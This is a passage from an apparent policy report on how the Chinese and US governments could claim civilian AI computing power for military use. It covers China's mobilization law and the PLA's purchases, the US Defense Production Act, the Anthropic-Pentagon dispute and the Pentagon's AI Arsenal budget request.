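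The network has a commercial purpose, since it would let a hospital in Shanghai rent idle chips in Gansu. But it would also make it much easier to reallocate computing power centrally. Today, an official who wanted computing power from 50 data centers would have to find out what each one had, negotiate with or give orders to each owner, and adapt the software to each site. A national network would need a live register of available machines, a common way to submit jobs, and scheduling software that decides which job runs first. With those in place, an official could move military jobs ahead of civilian ones by changing a priority setting, and could later change it back.

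That would raise the share of civilian compute that China could convert in time for a war. It would also make diversion harder to see from outside, because no trucks would arrive at the building and its electricity use might barely change.

The hardware limits how far this can go. Chinese data centers use a mix of Nvidia chips, Huawei's Ascend chips and several lesser-known makes. Programmers write software for one family of chips, and moving it to another can take weeks and make it run considerably slower. A scheduler can treat two sites as interchangeable only if both can run the same program. If engineers combine different chips in one training run, the faster ones sit idle much of the time, waiting for the slower ones to finish.

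Distance between data centers also slows training. If two sites train a model with 70 billion weights together, they might have to exchange an update for every weight after each step. At two bytes per weight, each update is 140 gigabytes, which takes about 11 seconds to send over a link of 100 gigabits per second. Over 100,000 steps, that adds up to about 13 days. The delay is far smaller inside one data center, where thousands of chips exchange data at the same time over their own fast links. Researchers have found ways to exchange updates less often, but a scattered network is still a poor substitute for one large cluster.

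Running a finished model is much easier to spread across hubs. Each question is a separate job, so one can go to Gansu and the next to Guizhou. Chinese planners have aimed for a delay of about 20 milliseconds between hubs, which an analyst waiting for a translation would not notice. The network therefore suits large numbers of small jobs, such as translating intercepted messages or sorting satellite images, and a military at war would have many of them.

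Secrecy could still limit the military's use of the network. Running secret work on a network open to thousands of commercial customers is risky, and if the PLA requires physically separate machines, as the Pentagon does for its classified data, a priority setting will not be enough. Outsiders know little about the PLA's rules on this. But much military work is routine, and the network could handle that work first.

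### What the PLA has bought

Everything so far about military use of the network is inferred from the law and the engineering. Procurement notices are better evidence of what the PLA does, because they record what it has bought or tried to buy.

The PLA's early purchases of AI chips were small. *Silicon Twist* (Fedasiuk, Elmgren and Lu, 2022) identified 97 AI chips in PLA purchasing records from 2020, nearly all designed by American companies. Washington then banned exports of Nvidia's best chips to China, but the buying continued. In January 2024, Reuters described tenders in which a PLA unit in Wuxi sought three of Nvidia's A100 chips and later a single H100. These quantities might suit a laboratory but are far too small to train a leading model.

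Later records show that the PLA buys from many kinds of suppliers. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) examines 2,857 AI-related contract awards that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. State-owned arms companies and research institutes still led in contract wins, but nearly three-quarters of the 338 organizations that won at least two contracts were outside the traditional defense sector and reported no state ownership. This is good evidence that military-civil fusion works as a purchasing policy. It is weak evidence about who owns the chips the PLA uses, because most of the contracts were for software, services or equipment.

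The PLA has also taken an interest in commercial models. In October 2025 Reuters reported that a dozen PLA tenders from that year mentioned DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose models anyone can download, while only one mentioned Alibaba's Qwen. Tenders show what units wanted, but don't prove that they got working systems. Still, the preference makes sense, because an army can install a downloaded model on its own machines without the developer's data centers or consent. As in the United States, a civilian company has already paid for the training.

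None of these records involves a requisition. They show the military buying chips in small lots and adopting existing models, which at most displaces a few civilian customers. The PLA does not publish its most sensitive contracts, so total purchases must be higher, possibly much higher, but secret purchases would still not be requisitions. The powers in Chapter 10 so far show only what the state may do, under a revised law that has been in force for about two months.

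### Scarce chips

China's best AI chips are much scarcer than its data centers. The country has plenty of electricity, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best ones do less work per unit of power. In November 2026 the research group Epoch AI estimated that Huawei's site at Horinger, one of the largest AI data centers in China, has only about 7 percent of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. If the PLA took over all of Horinger, it would gain only that much capacity, and Huawei would lose one of the country's best clusters.

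The same military need takes a much larger share of China's civilian capacity than of America's. Späth cites estimates that the United States has about five times China's AI computing capacity, so a military need equal to 2 percent of the American total would be 10 percent of the Chinese total.

The last units of computing power a Chinese company gives up are also likely to be worth more. A company with plenty of chips can cancel its least promising experiments. One that is rationing chips has already done that, so a further cut falls on its main training run or its paying customers. It cannot quickly buy replacements, because every other Chinese company is also waiting for Huawei's chips. In the two-state game, this increases the civilian loss from going high, so China would need a larger military advantage to make diversion worthwhile. However, a government that is already behind may feel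 the military disadvantage more sharply.

China can have idle data centers and a chip shortage at the same time because many of the idle centers have older chips, have too few chips for a large training run, or are far from anyone who wants to use them. If these centers are good enough for the military, using them would take almost no computing power away from civilian companies. But if the military needs the newest clusters, it has to take them from the companies China relies on to keep up with the United States in AI.

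Beijing therefore has a good reason to leave those companies alone for as long as it can. The PLA gets a new model each time DeepSeek or Alibaba publishes one, and it can run smaller versions on modest hardware. Requisitioning the clusters that train these models would give the PLA more chips this year but worse models the year after. A government that expected a short war to start within weeks might accept that, but it would be a poor choice for a contest that lasts decades. Procurement records up to 2025 suggest that the PLA was still content to buy what it needed.

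## What powers does the US government have to claim private computing power?

Congress passed the Defense Production Act (DPA) in 1950, soon after the Korean War began. Title II of the act let the president requisition private property, but Congress allowed it to expire in 1953, according to Schadlow's *Rebooting the Defense Production Act* (2025). The act therefore no longer gives the government a requisition power like the one in Chapter 10 of China's mobilization law, although a few older statutes still allow seizures in narrower circumstances.

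Title I of the Defense Production Act survived, and it lets the government put its orders ahead of other customers' and, with more difficulty, decide how a scarce good is shared out. Title III helps companies finance new capacity, and the Trump administration has used it to support energy supplies.

### Rated orders

A rated order is a purchase order with a priority rating, a required delivery date, a signature and a statement that the supplier must follow the Commerce Department's priority rules. The government still pays for what it gets, and the supplier may not charge it more than other customers pay for the same thing.

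Rated orders are either DO or DX. A DO order goes ahead of every unrated order, and a DX order goes ahead of unrated and DO orders. If two orders with the same rating conflict, the supplier fills the one with the earlier delivery date first. Most military rated orders are DO, because the Pentagon reserves DX for its most urgent programs. In 2007, when roadside bombs were killing American troops in Iraq, Defense Secretary Robert Gates approved a DX rating for mine-resistant armored vehicles. As Schadlow explains, this put their builders first in line for parts and materials such as steel.

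A supplier generally has to accept a rated order for something it normally sells. It has 15 working days to answer a DO order and 10 to answer a DX order. It may refuse if it does not supply the item or if the buyer will not meet its regular terms of sale or payment, though the Commerce Department can override either reason. It may not use delays to other customers as a reason to refuse. If it cannot meet the delivery date, it has to reject the order and offer the earliest date it can meet. Willfully breaking these rules is a crime.

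A supplier that needs parts to fill a rated order puts the same rating on its own orders for those parts, and its suppliers do the same. A rating can therefore reach a company that has never dealt with the Pentagon.

In *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, Rozenshtein (2026) calls this priority power the act's workhorse. The government uses it regularly, including for software and IT services, and its legality is well established.

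### An order for 10,000 chips

Suppose the Pentagon sends a cloud company a DO-rated order for the exclusive use of 10,000 Grace Blackwell chips. The company rents these chips to the public, so it cannot refuse the order by saying it does not supply them. It has none to spare, so it orders 10,000 from a server manufacturer and puts the DO rating on that order. The manufacturer can finish servers containing 2,500 chips a week, and civilian orders fill its schedule for months. To meet the Pentagon's delivery date, it has to work only on the rated order for four weeks.

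| Customer | Chips | Promised by the end of | New date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon, through the cloud company | 10,000 | (new order) | Week 4 |
| Search company | 5,000 | Week 2 | Week 6 |
| Drug-discovery startup | 2,500 | Week 3 | Week 7 |
| University | 2,500 | Week 4 | Week 8 |

While it waits, the startup has to pay for the building it has leased and the engineers it has hired. Based on Phillips-Robins and colleagues' estimate of delay costs, four weeks would cost about $42 million for a 100-megawatt site, or about $2 million for the five megawatts the startup's chips would use.

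The startup probably could not recover this money. The act protects a supplier from damages for delays caused by obeying a rated order, and it does not compensate the customers whose orders are delayed.

How much a rated order disrupts other customers depends heavily on its delivery date. A supplier has to rearrange its schedule only enough to meet that date, so an order placed a year ahead might delay nobody. If the Pentagon wanted the chips next week, the cloud company would have to take them from customers who were already using them. That would be diversion, whereas the delays in the table are displacement.

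A rating also can't be enforced abroad. The server manufacturer can pass it on to Nvidia, an American company, but Nvidia can't use it to compel TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of its chips. Title I is therefore better for changing who gets the next chips than for increasing the number of chips. It also doesn't speed up the clearance of a building for classified work.

### Allocation across the civilian market

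Title I also lets the president allocate materials, services and facilities, which means controlling how a supply is divided among its users. The Commerce Department's rules provide for three types of allocation order. A set-aside would require Nvidia to reserve part of its output for future rated orders. A directive would require it to take or avoid a particular action, such as shipping to a certain customer. An allotment would cap the number of chips available for a particular use, such as consumer chatbots.

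An allotment could affect civilian AI far more than any single rated order, because it could limit a whole industry. During the Korean War, the government allocated aluminum, copper and other materials between military and civilian production. Rozenshtein also mentions that the government redirected medical supplies during the COVID-19 pandemic. But he cites James Baker, a former chief judge of the Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces, who has documented that the government has barely used the allocation power since the Korean War.

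The president must make two findings before controlling the general distribution of a material in the civilian market, both quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). The first is that the material is "scarce and critical" and essential to national defense. The second is that defense needs cannot otherwise be met without disrupting the civilian market enough to cause "appreciable hardship."

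In 2026, AI chips would easily meet the first condition, but the second would be harder to meet because military needs are still small. Ordinary rated orders could probably cover a need the size of the spy agencies' $9 billion request without much disruption. A president could make a stronger case if a war cut off chips from Taiwan, since the armed forces and civilian companies would then be competing for the chips already in the country.

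Congress may narrow Title I. A House committee voted 41–0 in April to advance the DPA Modernization Act, which would extend the law to September 2031 but limit the president's use of the priority powers to declared national emergencies, declared natural disasters and public health emergencies. This limit might have little effect, because presidents declare national emergencies on their own authority and dozens are already in force. The bill had no Senate companion as of mid-August.

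### An expiry date in December

The act is in force in early December 2026, but most of it expires on December 11 unless Congress extends it again. A stopgap spending law, printed in the Congressional Record (2026), set that date by replacing "September 30, 2026" with "December 11, 2026" and did not change the act's powers. The president signed the law on September 2, according to GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*.

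Short extensions of the Defense Production Act have become normal. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026) reports that in December 2025 Congress moved the act's expiry date from January 30 to September 30. The act lapsed in October and November 2025, and before that from October 1990 to August 1991, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog.

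If the act lapses again, agencies will not be able to issue new rated contracts or add ratings to unrated ones. According to the law firm Haynes Boone, they could arguably still place rated orders under existing rated contracts that set general terms and leave the quantities for later. The protection from lawsuits is one of the few provisions that do not expire. During the lapse of 1990–91, which covered the whole Gulf War, President George H. W. Bush used older laws to keep priority orders moving. A lapse this December would therefore inconvenience the Pentagon but still leave a wartime president with options.

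### The dispute with Anthropic

The most prominent recent threat to use Title I arose from a dispute over how the military could use an AI model, not from a shortage of chips. In July 2025, Anthropic and the Pentagon signed a $200 million contract that barred the military from using Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that all the department's AI contracts allow "any lawful use" within 180 days. He met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on February 24 and threatened to invoke the DPA unless the company accepted the Pentagon's terms by that Friday.

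After Anthropic refused, the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk instead of invoking the Defense Production Act (DPA). The designation restricted the use of Claude by the military and by defense contractors in their Pentagon work. Rozenshtein had pointed out before the deadline that the two threats were hard to reconcile. A DPA order would have treated Claude as so essential that the government had to compel access to it, while the designation treated it as too dangerous to use.

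The Pentagon based the exclusion on two laws, so Anthropic challenged it in two courts. In August a federal judge in San Francisco found one designation unlawful. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reports in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that the judge considered it unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On September 25 the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the other designation 2–1. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, wrote that the Pentagon had sufficient grounds to see continued use of Claude as a national-security risk, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

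The two rulings concern different laws, so Anthropic's victory in California does not remove the designation that the appeals court upheld. On October 13 the company asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. In its petition, it argues that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of hostility or bad motive, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). It also argues that the secretary skipped the notice and chance to respond that Congress required.

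The court had not decided on the request as of November 20, when Morse (2026) reviewed the case in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* Morse expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed panel rulings that favored the executive branch in three major cases since 2018, but three cases are weak evidence for a forecast. The designation remains in effect for now.

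The cost to Anthropic is unclear. The $200 million contract gives a sense of scale, but some of that money may already have been paid, and the figure leaves out other losses, such as defense contractors possibly dropping Claude from unrelated work to be safe. Anthropic was short of compute, so it could probably sell other customers any capacity the Pentagon gave up.

The Pentagon has suffered too. *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* (Toh and Mullins, 2026), written in late October, said it was still unclear whether the department had found an adequate replacement for Claude. The department was relying more on OpenAI but was reportedly struggling to remove Claude from critical systems. It did reach deals with other AI companies that seem to give it more control over how it uses their models.

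The dispute took no computing power from civilian users, and may have freed some for them. It is more likely to affect investment by scaring investors. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports that Anthropic's lawyers argue the ruling leaves American companies open to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands. If investors agree, they will see a military contract as riskier than its revenue suggests, especially for a company that wants to limit how customers use its models.

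### Demanding a different product

Rozenshtein shows that if the Pentagon had used the Defense Production Act (DPA) in February, the legality of its order would have depended on what it demanded. If it had demanded the ordinary Claude service ahead of other customers, it would have been using the same power that gives priority to government steel orders, and Anthropic would have had little basis to object.

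An order for Claude without the two contractual limits would have been a harder case. The government could argue that this was the same model, with the same weights, on different terms of sale. The allocation power lets the president distribute services "upon such conditions" as he thinks necessary. Anthropic could reply that its limits are part of the service and that it sells no version without them. It could also point to the rules on rated orders, which by default let a supplier refuse a buyer who will not meet its regular terms. Rozenshtein thinks both sides have a real argument, but that the breadth of the allocation power arguably favors the government.

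An order to retrain Claude without its built-in safety restrictions would have been the hardest to defend, because a retrained model looks much more like a new product. Some agencies believe they can force a company to accept contracts for things it does not ordinarily make. Baker argues that Congress would have had to grant that power clearly, and it did not. The Supreme Court has also become suspicious of agencies that claim vast powers under vague laws, and it used that reasoning to strike down the core of the Trump administration's emergency tariffs.

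The government could argue that the act covers forced retraining, because its definition of "services" includes developing critical technology. But courts were reluctant to help when the FBI tried to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones in 2015 and 2016. The FBI relied on a weaker law, so those cases are only a partial guide. Forced retraining would also raise an unsettled free-speech question, since training decisions might count as expression.

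The same reasoning applies to data centers. An order for chips or computing time that a company already sells is about as legally safe as a DPA order can be. An order to build a sealed wing with separate cables and cleared staff looks more like a demand for a new service, at least if the company has never done classified work. A cloud provider that already runs classified regions would find it much harder to argue that the service is new, so the companies that have invested most in serving the military are also the easiest to compel.

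Threatening a company with an order can work even if the order would fail in court. Rozenshtein expects a company that received a formal order to comply under protest, because of the criminal penalties, and immediately ask a judge to block it. Many companies would rather negotiate than go through that. Anthropic didn't back down, but other leading AI companies had reportedly accepted the Pentagon's terms for unclassified work before Hegseth made his threat.

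### National Security Presidential Memorandum 11

On June 5, 2026, President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which directs military and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster. Section 2(c) addresses the problem that the Anthropic dispute exposed. It requires agencies to ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means," that no company can disable or degrade an AI system that American personnel depend on, prevent its use, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval.

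Section 3(b) directs agencies to end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies, including subcontractors, that repeatedly act against these policies. An agency head can grant an exception for up to a year.

In *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, Vinh Nguyen, a former AI official at the NSA, describes the memorandum as a way to manage the agencies' dependence on computing infrastructure they do not own and models they cannot build. The agencies therefore offer large contracts and use termination as the penalty. His co-author Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, sees more continuity with the Biden administration's policy than the White House admits. He also asks how the country benefits from losing access to one of its leading AI companies.

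The ban on degrading a system could affect access to compute as well as disputes over use. Cloud companies slow some customers down when demand is high. If a contract treated slower service for the military as degradation, the company would have to protect the Pentagon's share during a shortage and slow only its civilian customers. The Pentagon would then have a kind of priority without placing a rated order. The clause also gives agencies a reason to run models on machines that the supplier cannot access, which favors sealed government sites over shared commercial ones. These effects will depend on the wording of contracts, most of which will never be public.

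Section 4(b) gave White House officials 90 days, until September 3, to write a roadmap for giving all national-security agencies adequate access to advanced computing. They were to write it with the Pentagon, the Department of Energy and the intelligence agencies. The roadmap is supposed to include new high-security AI facilities and a range for testing AI systems.

It is unclear whether officials finished the roadmap. The memorandum does not require them to publish it, and a plan for classified facilities might well be secret. Carrying out the roadmap would also take money, and the stopgap law that extended the DPA stops the Pentagon from starting most projects that Congress did not fund in fiscal 2026. New sites would generally have to wait for a full-year budget or an exception.

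The memorandum does not requisition chips or put a priority rating on any order. It applies to what agencies buy, does not change existing law, and calls for security partnerships with "willing" companies. The strategic reserve it creates is made up of AI experts from outside the government.

### A standby reserve of commercial chips

In *The US military needs a commercial backup plan for an AI chip crisis*, Carroll (2026) proposes a reserve of computing power instead. Carroll, a Space Force major and fellow at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, worries that a war could suddenly force the military to retrain its models on new battlefield data. Retraining could take thousands of chips, and the classified data centers might not have enough.

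The Pentagon could stockpile spare chips at its classified sites. Carroll objects that these chips would sit idle between crises, that buying them would raise prices for commercial users, and that there still might not be enough for a war with China. She would rather let the military run classified work in commercial data centers during emergencies defined beforehand. Software would control who could see the data and make sure none of it stayed behind. She estimates that this could cut the time needed to retrain a critical model from weeks to days.

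Her comparison is the Civil Reserve Air Fleet, in which airlines promise aircraft to the military for emergencies and in return can compete for its peacetime transport business. The Pentagon pays for the flights without having to own the planes. It has called up the fleet only a few times, most recently in August 2021, to help move people evacuated from Afghanistan.

A similar contract for chips might set aside 10,000 of them at an agreed price. In normal times, the cloud company would rent them to civilian customers, probably at a discount, on terms that let it take them back at short notice. Unlike the startup in the earlier example, those customers would know the risk before they signed and could save their work often or keep a backup elsewhere. This would be a much fairer way to decide who loses computing power in a crisis than issuing a rated order without warning.

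The obvious objection is security, since commercial data centers may employ foreign nationals and have weaker physical protection than military sites. Carroll notes that Google Cloud already uses software controls to protect sensitive government data, but that data is unclassified. Current rules require separate hardware for secret material, and a single software flaw could expose a war plan to someone renting a nearby machine. Carroll accepts that such controls are not foolproof but argues that speed may justify the risk. This argument is much more plausible for a model trained on recent radar signals than for the names of informants.

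Cloud companies would also have less reason than airlines to join a reserve. Airlines join the Civil Reserve Air Fleet partly because they want the military's peacetime business, but cloud companies in 2026 can already rent out nearly every advanced chip they have, so the Pentagon would have to pay them well to accept interruptions. An aircraft can carry soldiers on the day it arrives, but a data center would be of little immediate use unless its software had been tested, its staff cleared and a secure connection set up before the emergency began.

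If the preparation worked, the reserve would raise c, the share of American civilian compute that could be converted to military use. That would reduce the pressure to divert chips in peacetime, but also make every new commercial data center in Texas look more threatening to the Chinese government.

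## How much computing power is the US military taking now?

So far the US government has sought more computing power mainly by asking Congress for money. Its largest public request is $29.5 billion for AI Arsenal, the Pentagon's proposed program of government-owned data centers and chips. The Pentagon published the request in April 2026. Congress had still approved none of the money when Senate appropriators released their own defense bill in November.

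### What AI Arsenal would buy

The Department of War's *Fiscal Year (FY) 2027 Budget Estimates* (2026) describe a program to build secure data centers at several sites at once and fill them with a first fleet of advanced GPUs and AI supercomputers. The centers would be fit for classified intelligence from the start. The Pentagon now pays for scattered clusters of chips but wants a single planned system, from large central sites down to small ones for units in the field.

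The description doesn't include the number of sites, chips or megawatts, so the number of chips can only be estimated roughly. If a finished AI data center costs $50 billion per gigawatt, including chips, and uses two kilowatts per chip, as the Abilene site does, each chip costs about $100,000, including its share of the building and power supply. At that price, $29.5 billion would pay for about 295,000 chips, three times as many as Abilene had in December 2025. If the extra security raised costs by half, it would pay for about 197,000.

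Civilian agencies might use some of these chips. A Pentagon official told DefenseScoop that the infrastructure would be "government-owned" and would support AI across the entire federal government (*DOD wants nearly $30 billion to modernize its AI supercomputing arsenal*).

The AI Arsenal program would start almost from nothing. The budget line that contains it received $2.1 billion in fiscal 2026, but none of that was for the program.

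News reports give different totals for AI Arsenal because it is part of a larger request. The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) includes a $46 billion request for "Sovereign AI Infrastructure," divided among three budget lines.

| Budget line | Request | Who would spend it | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Arsenal | $29.5 billion | Office of the Secretary | Secure data centers, GPUs and supercomputers |
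| Sovereign AI Infrastructure, procurement | $4.2 billion | DISA | Other equipment that AI systems need |
| Sovereign AI Infrastructure, operations | $12.3 billion | DISA | Operation and maintenance |

The $4.2 billion is a separate line for DISA, the agency that writes the Pentagon's cloud rules, and comes on top of AI Arsenal. Defence Blog's *Defense-wide budget reveals $4.2B request* mistakenly treated it as the whole program. Federal Budget IQ's *DISA's Expanding Budget* connects it to the agency's modernization plan, DISA Next. Two other summaries, Washington Technology's *A $1.5 trillion defense budget* (2026) and Greenberg Traurig's *Understanding the President's FY 2027 Budget Request for the Department of War*, call the entire $46 billion a "sovereign AI arsenal," which adds to the confusion.

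Despite the word "sovereign," the $46 billion in the overview includes some capacity that contractors, not the government, would own and operate. It also includes regional computing centers in the United States and abroad, some next to military headquarters, and data centers built into containers for use in the field.

### A request without a bill

Congress sets most of the Pentagon's budget in yearly spending bills, but the yearly request includes nothing for AI Arsenal. All $29.5 billion for it, and the other $16.5 billion for DISA, would have to come from a separate reconciliation bill, which the Senate can pass with a simple majority instead of the 60 votes most bills need.

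Jules Hurst, then the Pentagon's acting comptroller, said the department had put critical priorities in the reconciliation package to gain flexibility over how and when to spend the money, according to the trade publication MeriTalk. Congress had already passed a reconciliation law with defense money in 2025. The administration assumed such a bill in its 2027 defense request, for the second year in a row, according to the Congressional Research Service.

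*'A terrible risk'* (Novelly, 2026) reported that Senate appropriators were already doubtful by June about another reconciliation bill for defense. Congress went ahead with the yearly budget without one, and by August three of the four main committees had produced their versions, according to *How Congress is reshaping the administration's FY27 budget* (McDougall, 2026). *Appropriators weigh in on data centers, minerals loan* (Picon, 2026) reported that House appropriators also wanted scrutiny of data centers proposed for military bases. That scrutiny would cover the private projects planned on Army land.

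In November, Senate appropriators moved nearly $69 billion of the $350 billion reconciliation request into their yearly defense bill. Newsroom America's *Senate appropriators unveil $1.1T Pentagon spending bill* (2026) reports that they prioritized munitions, drones and Golden Dome, the planned missile defense system. It is unclear whether any of the $69 billion would go to AI Arsenal. Mike Rogers, the Republican who chairs the House Armed Services Committee, said that the $350 billion bill was "not going to happen" and that any smaller version would have to address the shortfall that Venezuela and Iran had left in the defense budget.

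The stopgap law that runs until December 11 does not help either, because AI Arsenal had no money last year.

The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* objects to one-time funding. It argues that companies invest in new capacity when they expect steady orders, and that one-time money gives them no reason to expect any. The committee's main example is munitions, but the argument applies at least as well to AI chips, which age quickly. If chips made up two-thirds of AI Arsenal's cost and lasted five years, replacing them would cost almost $4 billion a year. Under the Pentagon's published plan, funding for the entire budget line that includes AI Arsenal falls to $190 million in fiscal 2028.

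One-time money has also been slow to reach suppliers. According to the Senate Appropriations Committee, the Pentagon had committed only half of the defense money in the 2025 reconciliation law almost a year after Congress passed it. If Congress approved AI Arsenal this month and the Pentagon moved at the same pace, the Pentagon would have committed about $15 billion by the end of 2027, and many of the chips would arrive after that.

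### Comparing the request with private spending

Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that the biggest American technology companies are spending roughly $670 billion on computing clusters this year. AI Arsenal's $29.5 billion equals 4.4 percent of that amount. If the companies were spending $650 billion, the figure would be 4.5 percent, so small errors in the estimate hardly change the percentage.

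| Money | Amount | Compared with $670 billion | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing funds moved to buy computing for spy agencies | $0.8 billion | 0.1% | Transfer under way in May; amount spent not public |
| Spy agencies' chip request | $9 billion | 1.3% | White House approved it; needed Congress |
| AI Arsenal | $29.5 billion | 4.4% | Requested |
| All Sovereign AI Infrastructure, including AI Arsenal | $46 billion | 6.9% | Requested |

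These percentages compare unlike things, and most of the differences make the military share look too large. Most of the Pentagon's figure is a budget request, while the companies are already spending their money. The companies' figure also covers one calendar year, whereas Washington Technology describes the $46 billion as a multi-year investment. Fiscal 2027 runs to the end of September 2027, by which time private spending may well be higher. If the Pentagon spread AI Arsenal spending evenly over three years, it would spend about $9.8 billion a year, or 1.5 percent of this year's private total.

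A dollar spent on a hardened building also buys fewer chips than a dollar spent on an ordinary one, so the military's share of new chips would be smaller than its share of spending.

However, the comparison can also understate the military's share, because private companies build capacity for the government. Amazon announced a $50 billion program in 2025 to upgrade its government cloud, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. That is much more than the AI Arsenal request, and it does not need a vote in Congress. Amazon will presumably spend the money over several years, and many of the customers will be civilian agencies. But whatever it spends this year counts as private investment in the comparison, even if an intelligence agency later rents the chips.

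### The spy agencies' missing chips

The US military's intelligence agencies were short of Grace Blackwell chips in the spring of 2026, which suggests that the military was not taking a large share of advanced chips. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported two causes of the shortage besides the lack of suitable buildings. New models needed far more computing power than many specialists had expected even a year or two earlier. The agencies also could not make up for the shortage by renting machines in an ordinary data center, because their classified networks never connect to the public internet.

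Most of these causes have little to do with competition for chips. Commercial buyers faced the same worldwide shortage, but they had somewhere to put the chips they got. An agency without a suitable building could not have used the chips even if Nvidia had supplied it first.

While the secret $9 billion request went to Congress, the administration began moving $800 million from other purposes to buy computing capacity sooner. At $100,000 per chip, including buildings and power, that would cover about 8,000 chips, although renting would give the agencies more at first.

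The NSA also relied on Mythos, an advanced Anthropic model that runs more efficiently on the new chips but can use the previous generation. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, authorized the agency to keep using it even though the Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Officials said that a classified contract was almost finished and included a promise that the NSA would not use the model on Americans' data. The chip shortage probably made it harder for the government to do without a company it was trying to exclude.

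More chips alone would not have given the NSA access to ChatGPT, because OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon did not cover the agency, which needed a separate agreement.

Congress funds intelligence mostly through classified documents, so the public may never learn whether it approved the $9 billion.

### The SpaceX talks

Renting computing power from a private company is quicker than building data centers. SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, also runs large AI data centers. In July 2026, it was discussing a deal to give the Pentagon access to data center capacity worth billions of dollars, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed in Reuters' *Musk’s SpaceX in talks to provide computing power to the Pentagon* (2026). The Journal's sources said the talks could still fail, and Reuters could not confirm the report.

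SpaceX already had two large civilian customers. Google had agreed in June to pay it $920 million a month until mid-2029, and Anthropic was to pay $1.25 billion a month to run Claude, according to InternetUA's *Пентагон планує купити у SpaceX потужності для ШІ на кілька мільярдів доларів* (2026), which cited Bloomberg. The entire AI Arsenal request would cover their combined bill of $2.17 billion a month for less than 14 months.

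The Pentagon would probably have been a much smaller customer. At $3 billion over three years, for example, it would have paid about $83 million a month, or 4 percent of what Google and Anthropic were paying together.

It is unclear whether the talks produced a contract. The July reports do not mention any civilian customer losing capacity. Such a loss seems unlikely, since Google's contract has years to run and SpaceX could not simply give Google's chips to the Pentagon. A rated order could change that, but the reports describe an ordinary commercial negotiation.

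SpaceX also seems to have had capacity to sell. Its employees had discussed offering computing at lower prices than CoreWeave and similar companies, and it was expanding its sites in Mississippi. A company turning customers away would have little reason to undercut its competitors. The Pentagon would most likely have rented new or unused machines, though this would still have displaced any other company that wanted the same machines.

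Classified work needs separate hardware in a cleared building, so a deal would have done little for the spy agencies unless SpaceX built something new for them.

### A war that cost as much as AI Arsenal

The war with Iran increased the military's use of AI while draining the accounts that pay for some of it. Lackey (2026) argues in *The Pentagon's AI Strategy Has a Funding Problem* that this drain is the main obstacle to the White House's plans for faster adoption. Military commands usually buy AI software as a recurring service, with the same operations and maintenance money that pays for training, repairs and fuel. When a war uses up that money, software has to compete with flight hours for what is left.

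Lackey works for Onebrief, which sells AI planning software to military commands, and he acknowledges that it would benefit from the funding he wants. Official statements support his claim that the accounts were short. Hurst told a House committee in May that operations in Iran had cost $29 billion, almost exactly the price of AI Arsenal, and the Pentagon acknowledged that the figure was incomplete. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, later estimated the cost at $34 billion to $42 billion. Admiral Daryl Caudle, the head of the Navy, said his 2026 budget had not been prepared for the war and the Navy was already cutting training exercises, flight hours and instruction for recruits. Rogers's November comment about the hole in the budget suggests that the problem lasted.

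But the cuts Caudle described were to training and flying. They make it plausible that commands also delayed software purchases, but don't prove it. Other evidence suggests that military AI kept growing despite the shortage of operating money. GenAI.mil had 1.7 million users by the end of August, and the administration found $800 million for the spy agencies' computing in the middle of the war. The shortage probably hurt small suppliers and individual commands more than it hurt the large central programs.

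On June 24 the White House asked Congress for $87.6 billion in emergency funding, including $67.1 billion for defense. According to Lackey, the defense part included $17.3 billion for operating costs and $21 billion to replace munitions, but no dedicated money for AI software. The nearest item was $5.1 billion for "cybersecurity and autonomy." Lackey wants a dedicated line, which would protect software funding from other demands. The $17.3 billion would also help by easing pressure on the accounts that pay for software.

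The same pressure can affect computing power, because the Pentagon rents cloud capacity as a service. A command short of operating money may rent less, leaving more for civilian customers. Over a few months, a war could therefore reduce some military demand for chips even while targeting systems such as Maven use more.

### The military share and what secrecy hides

The large requests are for future capacity, so they are a poor guide to what the military uses now. The rest of its AI budget gives a better upper limit. Washington Technology puts the Pentagon's total AI request for fiscal 2027 at $58.5 billion. Excluding Sovereign AI Infrastructure leaves $12.5 billion, which also has to pay for software, research and command systems. If the Pentagon spent all of that on computing this year, it would equal 1.9 percent of the private total, so the real figure must be well below that.

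Secret spending could add to the military's use of computing power. The Department of War asks for $2.4 billion for "AI-Enabled Deterrence" and gives no public details. Intelligence agencies have much larger classified budgets, though the government publishes their total, which has been around $100 billion a year. If a tenth of that went to AI computing, it would be $10 billion, or 1.5 percent of private spending. That much would be surprising, because these agencies could not run the newest ChatGPT in May.

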